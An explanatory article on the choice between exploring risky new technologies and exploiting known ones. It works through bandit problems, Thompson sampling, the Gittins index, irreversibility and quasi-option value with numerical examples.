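# Exploring risky technologies versus exploiting known benefits

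## What is the choice between exploring and exploiting?

In decision theory, exploiting means using the option that looks best on present evidence, and exploring means trying or studying another option to learn about it. The two compete whenever the same money, time or people can serve only one of them. If a country keeps building the kind of power station it understands, it learns little about a new design, but building the new design means giving up, at least for a while, electricity it could have counted on. Exploring requires giving something up now, and anything learned from it is useful only later.

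The choice is often between an established technology with a known payoff (the safe option) and a new one that may turn out much better or much worse (the risky option). "Safe" here means that the payoff is predictable, even if it includes harm. A fuel that kills a predictable number of people each year is therefore still a safe option. The theory of such choices grew out of medicine and statistics, and it is usually presented as a gambling problem.

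### The bandit problem

A gambler faces several slot machines. Each pays out at random, at an average rate the gambler doesn't know and can learn about only by playing it. This is called the "multi-armed bandit problem", after "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains that the slang refers to the machine's tendency to rob its players. Each pull wins or loses money and also gives the gambler more information about that machine. The gambler wants the largest total winnings, which is a reason to play the machine with the best record so far, but a machine with a poor record after three pulls may only have been unlucky.

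The problem first arose in choosing treatments for patients. Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, argued that even meagre data can guide a decision that must be made before more data arrive. Thompson proposed giving each treatment to a share of patients equal to the probability that it is the better one. If the results so far make treatment A 70% likely to be better, 70% of the next patients get A. Thompson admitted that the rule was not the best possible, but expected it to spare many people "otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment", as quoted by the statistician Don Berry in an interview with Stangl, Inoue and Irony (2012), *Celebrating 70*. Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, then tested the rule by shuffling ball bearings in a cardboard box to produce the right odds. In one set of four runs, each with 40 trials,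 one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time. The rule gave the useless treatment 5, 9, 7 and 5 trials, compared with the 20 per run it would have received under an even split.

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed the problem again with two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head. The player chooses a coin for each toss and tries to make the expected winnings as large as possible. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can lose up to 50 cents a toss, on average, compared with someone who knows the better coin. Keeping a coin after heads and switching after tails cuts the worst long-run loss to 17.2 cents a toss. Robbins then gave a rule under which the average loss approaches zero. The player uses the coin with the better record, except on a sparse set of tosses reserved in advance for each coin. Those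 reserved tosses are pure exploration, and without them a player could drop the better coin after a bad start and never find out. Robbins saw the problem as a simplified version of "how we learn—or should learn—from past experience".

Robbins apparently did not know of Thompson's work, according to Jacko's 2019 survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, which traces the name "two-armed bandit" to 1956. Jacko also repeats the mathematician Peter Whittle's story that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

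The terms "exploration" and "exploitation" spread to the study of firms and other organisations through *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991). March counted search, experiment and innovation as exploration, and refinement, efficiency and execution as exploitation. An organisation that only explores has many undeveloped ideas and is good at none of them, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a mediocre routine.

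Medical researchers have been slow to adopt solutions to the problem, although it began in medicine. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, wrote that nobody had yet applied the bandit model to an actual trial. Part of the reason is that a rule that moves patients quickly to the apparently better treatment leaves few on the other, so the comparison between them stays weak. In simulations by Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, the design that maximised expected benefit needed only 14 to 26 patients per treatment, compared with 42 to 100 for the alternatives, but it was substantially less likely to detect a real difference. Thompson's cruder rule has done better in practice. Berry used a generalisation of it in I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial in which nine of 23 treatment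 arms have advanced to the final phase of testing, according to Sokolova and colleagues.

### Beliefs, payoffs and the worth of information

Suppose the choice is between an established technology that yields a benefit of 1 a year and a new one that yields 2 a year if it is good and 0 if it is bad. The new technology has a 40% chance of being good, and one year of use reveals whether it is. A benefit counts 0.9 times as much for each year it is delayed. Benefits can be measured in money, lives or anything else, as long as the unit is the same for both technologies.

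The 40% is a prior, the probability one gives to a hypothesis before new evidence comes in. The probability after the evidence is the posterior, and Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. Suppose a pilot study reports favourably on 80% of good technologies and on 30% of bad ones, and it reports favourably on this one. Bayes' rule weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicted the report:

posterior = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.32 / 0.50 = 64%

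An unfavourable report would have lowered the probability to 16%. The two reports are equally likely, and the average of 64% and 16% is the original 40%, so nobody can expect in advance that a study will make them more optimistic. A full year of use is stronger evidence than any pilot in this example, since it moves the probability to either 100% or 0%.

Much depends on where the prior comes from. When Berry had three sons and a fourth child on the way, he asked the statistician Frank Anscombe for the probability of another boy. Bayes' rule gives 4/5 if every underlying rate of boys is assumed to be equally likely. Using the same three births but a prior based on records of the sexes of children in real families, Berry got about 56%. Drug developers also have such records. Sokolova and colleagues point out that most treatments that reach late trials improve outcomes by only a few percentage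 points, so a supposedly neutral prior misleads because it expects huge effects. For a technology with few close precedents, there may be no such record. The 40% is then somebody's judgement, and another careful person might say 20%.

Expected value is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For one year of the new technology, it is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8. Any single year yields either 2 or 0, and 0.8 is the average expected over many such gambles.

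Discounting gives later payoffs less weight. At a factor of 0.9, a payoff of 1 counts as 0.9 after one year, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten. The established technology, used forever, then has a total value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The factor can represent impatience, or a 10% chance each year that something else makes both technologies obsolete. This rate is steep for a society, because anything that happens more than 44 years from now counts for less than one hundredth of its size.

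How much exploring is enough also depends on how much weight the future gets. Someone who cares only about the average payoff over an endless future can ignore the losses from any finite number of bad trials. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) notes that such a person has to keep returning to every option forever to avoid missing the best one. Someone who discounts future payoffs will eventually stop learning and may settle permanently on the worse option, even without making a mistake in reasoning.

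The value of information is how much better one expects to do by learning something before deciding. Suppose the society is choosing a technology for a single year and can first find out for free whether the new one is good. It would use the new one in the 40% of cases where it yields 2 and the old one otherwise, for an expected payoff of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. Without the information it would use the old technology and get 1, so the information is worth 0.4. The pilot study is worth less because it can be wrong. After a favourable report, the new technology has an expected payoff of 1.28. After an unfavourable one, the society keeps the old technology and gets 1. The expected payoff across both reports is 1.14, so the study is worth 0.14.

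Information is worth nothing if it cannot change the decision. Suppose a weaker study reports favourably on 50% of good technologies and 40% of bad ones. Even a favourable report would raise the probability that the new technology is good to only about 45%, and its expected payoff to 0.91, so the society would stay with the old technology whatever the study found. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) describes valuable information as "actionable". In this example, a study is worth paying for only if it could raise the probability above 50%.

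### Why looking one year ahead is not enough

One year of the new technology is worth 0.8 on average and one year of the old is worth 1, so a person who looks only one year ahead picks the old technology. A year later, nothing has happened to change the 40% chance that the new technology is good, so the person makes the same choice then and every year after. They never try the new technology, even if it is good and would have been worth twice as much each year.

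Russo and colleagues describe the same trap with three options. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in 2 of 5. The second and third both appear to succeed about 40% of the time, but the second is almost certainly no better than the first, while the third has a fair chance of being better. A short-sighted chooser would keep taking the first option almost indefinitely. Thompson's rule would try the third about 18% of the time and the second almost never. An option can therefore be worth trying because little is known about it, which its average payoff doesn't show.

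Organisations have further reasons to keep using familiar methods. March observed that the returns from exploration are less certain than those from exploitation, take longer to arrive, and often appear in another part of the organisation. Each year of practice with a familiar method also builds skill and improves results, which makes an untried alternative look worse by comparison, even where it would work better once people had learned to use it.

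None of this proves that the society should try the new technology. Someone who looks further ahead also counts the value of what the society would learn from the trial year, which depends on what the society can still do once it has the results.

### What the standard problem takes for granted

The gambler can stop playing. In one of Robbins's variants, the player pays a fee for each toss and quits once neither coin seems worth it. Much of the appeal of experimenting comes from being able to stop a bad trial, but many technologies don't allow this. For example, an engineered organism that breeds in the wild keeps breeding even if its makers want to end the trial.

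Losses are also limited. In the running example, the worst year yields 0, so a failed trial loses at most the 1 that the old technology would have yielded. The model that Villar and colleagues use for clinical trials scores each patient 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and then the next patient arrives. However badly a trial goes for the patient, the experimenter survives and can use the result. This assumption fails for a technology that could destroy the society trying it.

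The usual model also assumes that the machines are independent and that each stays unchanged while nobody is using it, as Cowan and Katehakis (2014) explain in *Multiarmed Bandits Under General Depreciation and Commitment*. A gambler disappointed by a new machine can therefore go back to the old one and find it as it was. Real technologies decay when people neglect them, because engineers retire and suppliers close. A new technology may also damage the old one directly, as a weed that spreads from one field spoils the crop in the next.

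Another assumption is that results come promptly. Jacko states this condition for medical trials, where doctors observe each patient's response before they treat the next. The running example allows a year for results. But a material can be in millions of buildings for decades before the first illnesses appear, and by then the society has in effect made the same choice millions of times without seeing any results.

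The standard problem also assumes that the gambler can learn about a machine only by playing it. Lizzeri and colleagues object that much real learning does not work this way. A government can assess a policy it has not adopted, and an investor can study a company without buying its shares. The pilot study above already departs slightly from the bandit problem. How much anyone can learn about a technology's dangers without using it is an empirical question, and the answer varies by technology.

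Finally, the simplest version of the choice assumes that one person decides, bears the losses and gets the benefits. March noted that the payoff of an option may depend on what others choose, and rival firms or countries can also watch each other's trials and wait for someone else to go first. Even with a single decision-maker, the losses and benefits can fall on different people. In a medical trial, some patients get the worse treatment, and the findings help other patients later. Berry remarks that people who run trials disagree about whether to aim for good treatment of patients in the trial as well as those treated after it.

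## When is it worth trying an option that can be dropped?

Suppose the society can drop the new technology after the trial year and go back to the old one, which works as well as before. The trial year itself yields 0.8 on average. After that the society knows which technology is better and uses it for ever. That future is worth 20 if the new technology is good (2 a year, discounted at 0.9) and 10 if it is bad, so on average it is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14. It begins a year late, so it counts 0.9 times as much:

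value of trying = 0.8 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.4

Never trying is worth 10. The society should therefore try the new technology, even though it will probably turn out to be useless.

The whole advantage of trying the new technology comes from the right to stop. If the society had to choose between adopting it permanently and never using it, adopting it would be worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8. With the right to stop, a failed trial loses 1, while a success adds 1 a year for ever, which is worth 10. A trial is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Someone who looks only one year ahead would require a 50% chance.

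Being able to stop also makes uncertainty attractive, because the society can keep the gains and end the losses early. For example, three new technologies could have the same average payoff of 0.8 a year. The first is certain to yield 0.8, and trying it for a year before going back to the old technology is worth 9.8, slightly less than never trying it. The second, from the running example, has a 40% chance of yielding 2 a year, and trying it is worth 13.4. The third has a 10% chance of yielding 8 a year and otherwise yields nothing, and trying it is worth 16.1.

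This preference for long shots depends on the possible loss being limited. If a bad technology did damage during its trial year, the trial would stop being worthwhile once the damage exceeded about 5.7 years of the old technology's benefit. The calculation assumes that the damage ends when the trial does.

### The Gittins index

The statistician John Gittins devised a single number for the value of an uncertain option, including the value of what one can learn from it. This number, the Gittins index, is the guaranteed yearly payment that would make someone indifferent between taking the payment forever and trying the option first, with the right to switch to the payment later.

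For the running example, call the payment x. Taking it from the start is worth 10x. Someone who tries the new technology gets 20 if it is good. If it is bad, they get nothing in the first year and x in every later year, which is worth 9x. Setting the two choices equal gives:

10x = 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 9x = 8 + 5.4x, so x = 8 / 4.6 ≈ 1.74

The index is more than twice the average payoff of 0.8. Even if the old technology yielded 1.7 a year, interrupting it for a year to try the new one would be worthwhile.

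The gap between the index and the average payoff shrinks as evidence comes in. Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* tabulates the index for drugs that either work or fail, also with a discount factor of 0.9. For a drug with an estimated 50% chance of success, the index is 0.70 with hardly any evidence and 0.55 with the longest record in the table. A less-tested drug can therefore have a higher index than a better-tested one, even if its estimated chance of success is lower. In one comparison, each drug has one more failure than it has successes, but one drug has a much shorter record. The drug with the shorter record has a lower estimated success rate, but its index is 0.5163 compared with 0.5156 for the other, so it should be used next.

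Under Gittins's theorem, which he and a colleague first presented in 1972, the best policy for any number of options is always to use the one with the highest index. This was a surprise because each index depends only on its own option, and one might expect the best choice to depend on the whole set. Weber repeats Peter Whittle's story of an eminent colleague who said the bandit problem was "not of such a nature" that it could be solved.

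One proof uses an imaginary casino that charges a fee for each play. The casino sets each machine's fee at the most a gambler would pay to play at least once more, with the right to stop afterwards. This fee is the machine's index. If the results are disappointing and the gambler is about to leave, the casino lowers the fee just enough to make another play worthwhile. No gambler can expect to profit under these terms, so expected winnings can never exceed expected fees. The fee on each machine can only fall, and playing one machine doesn't change the fee on another. A gambler who always plays the machine with the highest index therefore pays the largest fees first, which maximizes the discounted total of fees. That gambler also breaks even exactly, so their winnings are as large as possible too.

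The proof assumes that the machines are independent, that idle ones do not change, and that the gambler plays one machine at a time and discounts at a constant rate. Few real choices between technologies meet all of these conditions. A country usually runs several kinds of power station at once, and an accident in one reactor is evidence about others of similar design. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) call the theorem "rather fragile" for this kind of reason. They still recommend comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent sure one, because policies built this way often perform well in problems where nobody can compute the best policy.

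### Which untested option to try first

A society may also have several untested options and have to pay to find out what each is worth. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined a research department looking for a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop two processes, but will use only one in the end:

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
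| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 20%, otherwise 0 |
| Value if it is the only one developed | 55.5 | 19.7 |

The department should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper and quicker to develop, saves more on average and is less risky. At an interest rate of 10% per period, starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, the department never has to pay for alpha, and if omega fails, alpha is still available. If the department started with alpha, half the time it would find a saving of 100 and stop without learning whether omega would have saved 240.

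Weitzman's general rule gives each option a reservation value, which is the reward already in hand that would make the searcher indifferent between stopping and investigating that option. This value is the Gittins index for this kind of search. If results arrive at once, the reservation value z is set so that the cost of investigating equals the average amount by which the result would exceed z, with the excess counted as zero when the result is below z. If an option costs c to investigate and yields R with probability p and nothing otherwise, then z = R − c/p. Weitzman's full formula also allows for delay, and gives 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha. The searcher investigates the option with the highest reservation value first, and stops once the best result so far exceeds every remaining reservation value.

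Making a poor result worse does not change this order. If alpha's lower saving were 0 instead of 55, alpha alone would be worth only about 30, but its reservation value would still be 55.8. The order depends on the chance of a result good enough to end the search. Weitzman therefore recommended investigating the riskier options early, "in hopes of striking it rich early and ending the search".

This advice suits research and development, where the department finds out that a process is bad before relying on it. It applies less well when the test itself can do harm. Weitzman's formula can account for a known probability that an investigation ends in an accident that wipes out all rewards and stops the search. In one special case, a miner with a single digging machine should rank the mines by the gold in each divided by the chance that digging there breaks the machine, and start with the highest.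 A rich mine can therefore come last if digging there is likely to break the machine.

In the example of alpha and omega, choosing the right order gains less than 1%, though Scully and Terenin point to search problems in which looking only one step ahead does worse by an arbitrarily large margin. The rule also fails easily. For example, if the department could afford only one project, it should choose alpha. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, found that both the order and the stopping point can change if the searcher can adopt an option without investigating it first, as societies often do with technologies.

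### How long to wait for a success

In the running example, one year of use shows whether the technology is good. More often, a good technology succeeds only occasionally, so a year without success could mean that it is bad or that its users were unlucky. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, studied this kind of good-news learning, in which a success reveals that the technology is good. Their examples include a health authority deciding how many patients should get a new drug and an oil company drilling at a new site.

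The safe option yields s a year. The risky option yields nothing if it is bad. If it is good, it produces an average of λ successes a year, at random times, and yields an average of g a year. A single success proves that it is good. Until one occurs, the user becomes steadily more pessimistic and at some point should give up.

To find that point, let p be the current probability that the risky option is good, and r the yearly discount rate. Using the risky option costs s − gp a year in immediate payoff. In return, it brings a first success at a rate of λp a year, and a success raises the payoff from s to g for ever, which is worth (g − s)/r. At the point of giving up, a little more time without success makes no difference, because the user was about to stop anyway. The cost and the benefit are therefore equal there:

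s − gp = λp(g − s)/r, so p = rs / (rg + λ(g − s))

Someone who ignores the value of learning would stop as soon as p fell below s/g. With s = 1, g = 2, one success a year on average and the same discounting as before (r ≈ 0.105), they would stop below 50%, whereas the best cut-off is 8.7%. If a society starts at p = 40% and has no success, p falls to 20% after a year and to 8.7% after about 1.9 years. Until then, the society accepts a lower immediate expected payoff in order to learn.

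*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) gives the corresponding formula for trials in separate periods. If a good technology always succeeds within a year, the cut-off is 1 in 11, as in the running example. If a good technology instead pays 4 in half of all years and nothing in the others, the cut-off rises to about 15%, and a society that starts out 40% confident that the technology is good should give up after two failed years.

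### When the only news is a breakdown

We learn how good many technologies are from their failures. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, give the example of lithium-ion batteries in aircraft, which are lighter than the older nickel–cadmium batteries. After they were suspected of causing several fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350.

In the simplest version of this bad-news learning, a good technology never breaks down and a bad one does so at random, so a single breakdown proves that the technology is bad. Each year without a breakdown makes society more confident that it is good. If a bad technology breaks down once a year on average, a society that starts out 40% confident becomes 64% confident after one year without a breakdown, 83% after two and 99% after five. The best policy is therefore to keep using the technology until it breaks down. If good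 technologies also fail occasionally, society may still be confident enough to continue after one breakdown.

The cut-off for starting is the same as before. Lizzeri and colleagues show that the formula depends only on how quickly the faster kind of news arrives, not on whether that news is good or bad. If a bad technology breaks down only once in 50 years on average, the cut-off rises from 8.7% to 46%, so a society that starts at 40% should not try it. The right to stop is worth little if the society will probably use a bad technology for decades before learning that it should stop.

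A society that waits for successes may drop a good technology too soon. One that watches for breakdowns never does this in the simplest version of the model, but it may use a bad technology for a long time and then bear the loss when it breaks down. Keller and Rady assume that this loss is limited and that the user then returns to the older technology.

### Why good explorers can settle on the worse option

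In the good-news example, the society gives up after 1.9 years without success, and 14% of good technologies would produce no success in that time. The society never returns to these, because without further use the probability that the technology is good stays at 8.7%. The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a seller who experiments optimally with prices can likewise settle permanently on the wrong one. The best policy is to balance the expected losses from further trials against those from a mistake, which means stopping at some point even though some risk of a mistake remains.

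Keller and colleagues note that such mistakes become rarer as the user becomes more patient, or if the safe option is less rewarding. Patience has a large effect in the good-news example, starting at 40%:

| Yearly discount factor | Probability at which the society gives up | Years without success before giving up | Good technologies dropped by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.5 | 61% |
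| 0.9 | 8.7% | 1.9 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 4.2 | 1.5% |

A fixed horizon has a similar effect. In the running example, where one year of use is conclusive, an official who cares only about the current year needs a 50% chance of success before trying the new technology. An official with two years left needs 34%, and one with five years left needs 20%, compared with 9% for someone who plans indefinitely. It therefore makes sense to explore early, while there is still time to use the results. Under a series of officials with short terms, exploration can stall even though the society lasts. Lizzeri and colleagues describe a "learning trap" in which each short-lived decision-maker leaves the better option unexplored because they won't be there to benefit.

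People may also come to underrate the options they drop. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, explains that someone who overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the error, while someone who underrates it stays away and doesn't. The bias remains even if people choose the option less often instead of dropping it. Someone who applies Bayes' rule to a correct prior avoids the bias. In the good-news example, they give a dropped technology an 8.7% chance of being good, and 8.7% of dropped technologies are good. But people who judge technologies by their past results alone will tend to underrate the ones they gave up early. Lizzeri and colleagues prove that users, whether patient or impatient, will eventually settle on the better option if they can devote even a small part of their learning to options they are not using.

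## How does a step that cannot be undone change the choice?

Suppose that once the society adopts the new technology, nobody can get rid of it. As before, adopting it permanently is worth 8, and never adopting it is worth 10. The society may also be able to keep using the old technology for a year while scientists study the new one without releasing it. If the study is free and settles the question, the society will adopt the new technology only if it is good:

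value of studying first = 1 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10) = 13.6

This is 3.6 more than the society can get from any final decision made today, and the whole gain comes from keeping the choice open for a year. A less conclusive study is worth less. The pilot study described earlier would gain the society 1.26 if the society had to make a final decision afterwards.

Let p be the probability that the technology is good. Adopting now is worth 20p and studying first is worth 10 + 9p, so the society should adopt without waiting for a conclusive study only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. When the society could drop the technology after a year, a 9% chance of success was enough to justify trying it. Someone who compares only the average payoffs of adopting now and never adopting would choose permanent adoption at any probability above 50%.

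### Quasi-option value

Economists worked out this argument for decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry in the same year, showed that the usual way of weighing costs and benefits is biased towards development that nobody can reverse. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later restated the argument in a simple form. An owner can develop a piece of land now or leave it wild and decide again later. Let B₁ be the benefit in the first period and B₂ the benefit in the second, with 1 standing for developed land and 0 for wild land. The second-period benefit also depends on something unknown today, θ, which the owner will learn before the second decision. Writing E for an average over the possible values of θ, the two choices are worth:

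develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

wait: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

An owner who waits learns θ and then picks the better use of the land, so the maximum is inside the average. An analyst who replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages before comparing them puts the maximum outside:

wait, using averages: B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The amount by which this understates the value of waiting is the quasi-option value:

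quasi-option value = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The value of learning θ before choosing is never negative, because someone who knows θ can always do at least as well as someone who doesn't. In the running example, the future is worth 14 on average if the society learns θ before it chooses, and 10 if it has to choose using only the averages. The difference of 4 comes a year later, so it is discounted to 3.6.

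Using averages can reverse the decision. Suppose the new technology has a 70% chance of being good, and adopting it now is worth 14. An analyst who uses averages values waiting a year at 1 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6 and recommends adopting now. But waiting is actually worth 16.3, because there is a 30% chance that the study would keep the society from adopting a useless technology it could never drop. Fisher wrote that generations of cost–benefit analysts had made this mistake, and admitted to having made it too.

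The case for waiting doesn't require a dislike of risk, since the calculation only compares averages, but it does require learning something in the meantime. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, so uncertainty and irreversibility alone are not enough to justify waiting. If no evidence will arrive during the year, waiting gains nothing, and a society that postpones the decision without studying the technology will face the same choice a year later.

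### The option to delay an investment

Business investment raises the same problem. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* considers a firm that can spend a fixed sum on a factory and cannot get the money back. Next year the price of the factory's product will rise or fall and then stay where it is. Building now may be profitable on average, but if the firm waits a year, it can avoid building if the price falls. The book compares the opportunity to build to a call option, the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. Building now uses up the option, so the factory's expected earnings have to cover the option's value as well as the cost of the factory.

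Fisher argued that the value of this option is the same as the quasi-option value. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed that they measure different things. Quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from waiting. In the running example, both are 3.6 because the society gives up nothing by waiting. If the chance of success is 70%, the quasi-option value is 2.7, but a year of the old technology yields 0.4 less on average than a year of the new one, so the net gain from waiting is 2.3. The net gain is the better guide to whether to wait, since the loss from waiting can exceed even a large quasi-option value.

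### When the prospect of learning does not call for caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry considered either an all-or-nothing step or benefits that rise in proportion to the size of the step. Many decisions about technology concern how much of something to use, and the harm may build up with use. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a general condition for these cases. Let x be the size of the first step and p the probability, once the evidence is in, that the technology is good. Let J(x, p) be the most the society can then expect from the future. The condition is:

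if ∂J/∂x is concave in p, the best x is no larger when better information is coming

Here ∂J/∂x is the future gain from a slightly larger first step. As with the pilot study, better information spreads beliefs out without changing their average. If ∂J/∂x is a concave function of beliefs, its graph bends downwards, so this spread lowers its average. The prospect of learning then lowers the expected future gain from a larger first step and leaves today's gain unchanged, so the society should take a smaller step. If the graph bends upwards, the prospect of learning is a reason to take a larger one.

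Permanent adoption in the running example meets the condition. The society either adopts or doesn't, so the slope becomes the difference between having adopted and still being free to choose, which is 20p − 10 when p is below 50% and zero above that. Without a study, p stays at 40% and the difference is −2. With a conclusive study, the difference is −10 in the 60% of cases where the technology is bad and 0 otherwise, which averages −6. The prospect of the study therefore makes early adoption worse by 4, or 3.6 after discounting, as before.

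The condition can fail for a substance whose harm accumulates. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models people who consume a good that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on their total consumption. Scientists learn more about the toxicity between the first period and the second. Better science affects first-period consumption in two opposite ways. People can expect to be better off later because they will adjust their consumption to what scientists find, so they have less reason to hold back now. But their later consumption will also vary more with the findings, which leads people who save against an uncertain future to consume less now.

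Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. Economists often measure this by relative risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra unit, and if γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. When γ is the same at every level of consumption, Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of better science justifies consuming less now if γ is below 1, more if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1. More generally, the prospect of better science justifies caution only if people's "prudence", a measure of how strongly they save against future risks, is more than twice their aversion to risk. Published estimates of γ ranged from 0.1 to 100, so they did not establish which case applies.

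These results assume that people can reduce the toxic stock later as much as they like. Gollier and colleagues then added the constraint that it can shrink only by natural decay. In their examples, the best evidence considered moves a 50% probability of high toxicity to either 70% or 30%. With γ = 0.5, the prospect of this evidence cuts the best first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With γ = 1, the prospect of learning is a reason for caution only if the constraint applies and the evidence is good enough. With γ = 2, the two effects work in opposite directions, and better evidence can either lower or raise consumption. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may explain why learning hardly affected the best policy in several well-known climate models, since many such models used γ = 1 and had no such constraint.

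Others think the case for caution is more robust. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, point out that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary. If it fails, expecting some kinds of information will justify a larger first step, but expecting the particular study a society is waiting for may still justify a smaller one. They also dispute the role of risk aversion. In the usual models, γ measures both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. When the researchers separated the two in simulations of a savings problem, learning led people to keep less in reserve only if they strongly disliked uneven consumption, whatever their attitude to risk. Such people expect to gain from learning later and want to enjoy some of that gain now.

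The effect still isn't universal. De Lara (2009) reviewed the main models in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* and concluded that only a restricted class of preferences calls for caution whatever the information. In a later survey, Gollier and Treich judged the economic basis for the intuition that more uncertainty calls for more flexibility to be weak, because other effects interfere. The original result still holds for an all-or-nothing step, such as releasing an organism that breeds in the wild. But when the choice is how much of a chemical to use, the prospect of better evidence is not by itself a reason to use less.

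### Caution can be irreversible too

Precautions often involve spending that nobody can recover. A power company that installs filters cannot resell them for much if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, described how a society that expects to learn more is therefore pulled in two directions. It may want to emit less now, in case the damage is serious and permanent, or to invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment is a waste. In Kolstad's work, faster learning is a reason to emit less if all the cost of pollution control can be recovered. If some of it cannot, faster learning can be a reason to emit either more or less.

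In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) gives the example of a government that can permanently end emissions of 300,000 tons a year by spending $2 billion that it cannot recover. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears naturally each year. The damage per ton rises and falls unpredictably, by around 20% in a typical year. At an interest rate of 4%, ending emissions now would avoid damage worth $2.5 billion on average, a net gain of $0.5 billion. Under the ordinary cost–benefit rule, the government should act once the damage reaches $16 a ton, so at $20 it should act now. But keeping the right to act later is worth $0.78 billion, more than the net gain from acting now. The best policy is to wait until the damage reaches $32 a ton, because the damage might fall instead and make the spending unnecessary.

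Greater uncertainty is a reason to wait longer. If the damage typically changes by 40% a year, the threshold rises to about $60. Longer-lasting pollution is a reason to act sooner. Pindyck's formula gives a threshold of about $27 if 1% of the pollution disappears each year, and about $21 if none does. Even then, the threshold is twice what the ordinary rule gives. Pindyck found that uncertainty raises the threshold by the same factor if each extra ton does more damage as pollution accumulates. The result depends on the assumption that the government can never recover the cost. The example also has no point beyond which an ecosystem collapses, which makes waiting less dangerous.

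Delay can also close off a choice. In the running example, suppose the society might lose the chance to adopt the new technology during the study year, perhaps because the only firm able to build it goes out of business. The society would then be left with the old technology for good. Whether it should wait depends on this risk and on how promising the technology looks:

| Chance that the new technology is good | Value of adopting now | Value of studying first, with no risk of losing the chance | Risk of losing the chance above which adopting now is better |
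|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 13.6 | none |
| 60% | 12 | 15.4 | 63% |
| 80% | 16 | 17.2 | 17% |
| 90% | 18 | 18.1 | 1.2% |

At 40%, the society should not adopt the new technology permanently, even if this is its last chance, because the old one is better on average. At 90%, the study is so unlikely to change the decision that even a small risk of losing the chance to adopt outweighs the benefit of waiting for it. Any other loss that the society cannot reverse later, including deaths that the new technology would have prevented during the year, also counts against waiting.

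### How hard a technology is to undo

Few technologies are as easy to drop as a slot machine, and few are completely permanent. One way to measure the difference is by the cost of getting out. Suppose the society tries the new technology for a year and, if it is bad, can return to the old one by paying c:

value of trying = 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (10 − c)) = 13.4 − 0.54c

If getting out is free, the value is 13.4, as in the reversible trial. Once getting out costs 10, it is no longer worthwhile, and the value falls to 8, as with permanent adoption. If the society can learn about the new technology only by using it, the society should try it as long as getting out would cost less than about 6.3 years of the old technology's benefit. If a free and conclusive study is available, the society should study first even if getting out costs nothing, because the old technology yields more on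 average than the new one during the year of study.

The cost of abandoning a technology depends partly on what happens to the things it has released. A pollutant that breaks down becomes less of a problem once people stop releasing it. A chemical that persists stays at about the same level until someone pays to remove it. An organism that breeds can become more expensive to remove with every year of delay, and at some point no amount of money may be enough.

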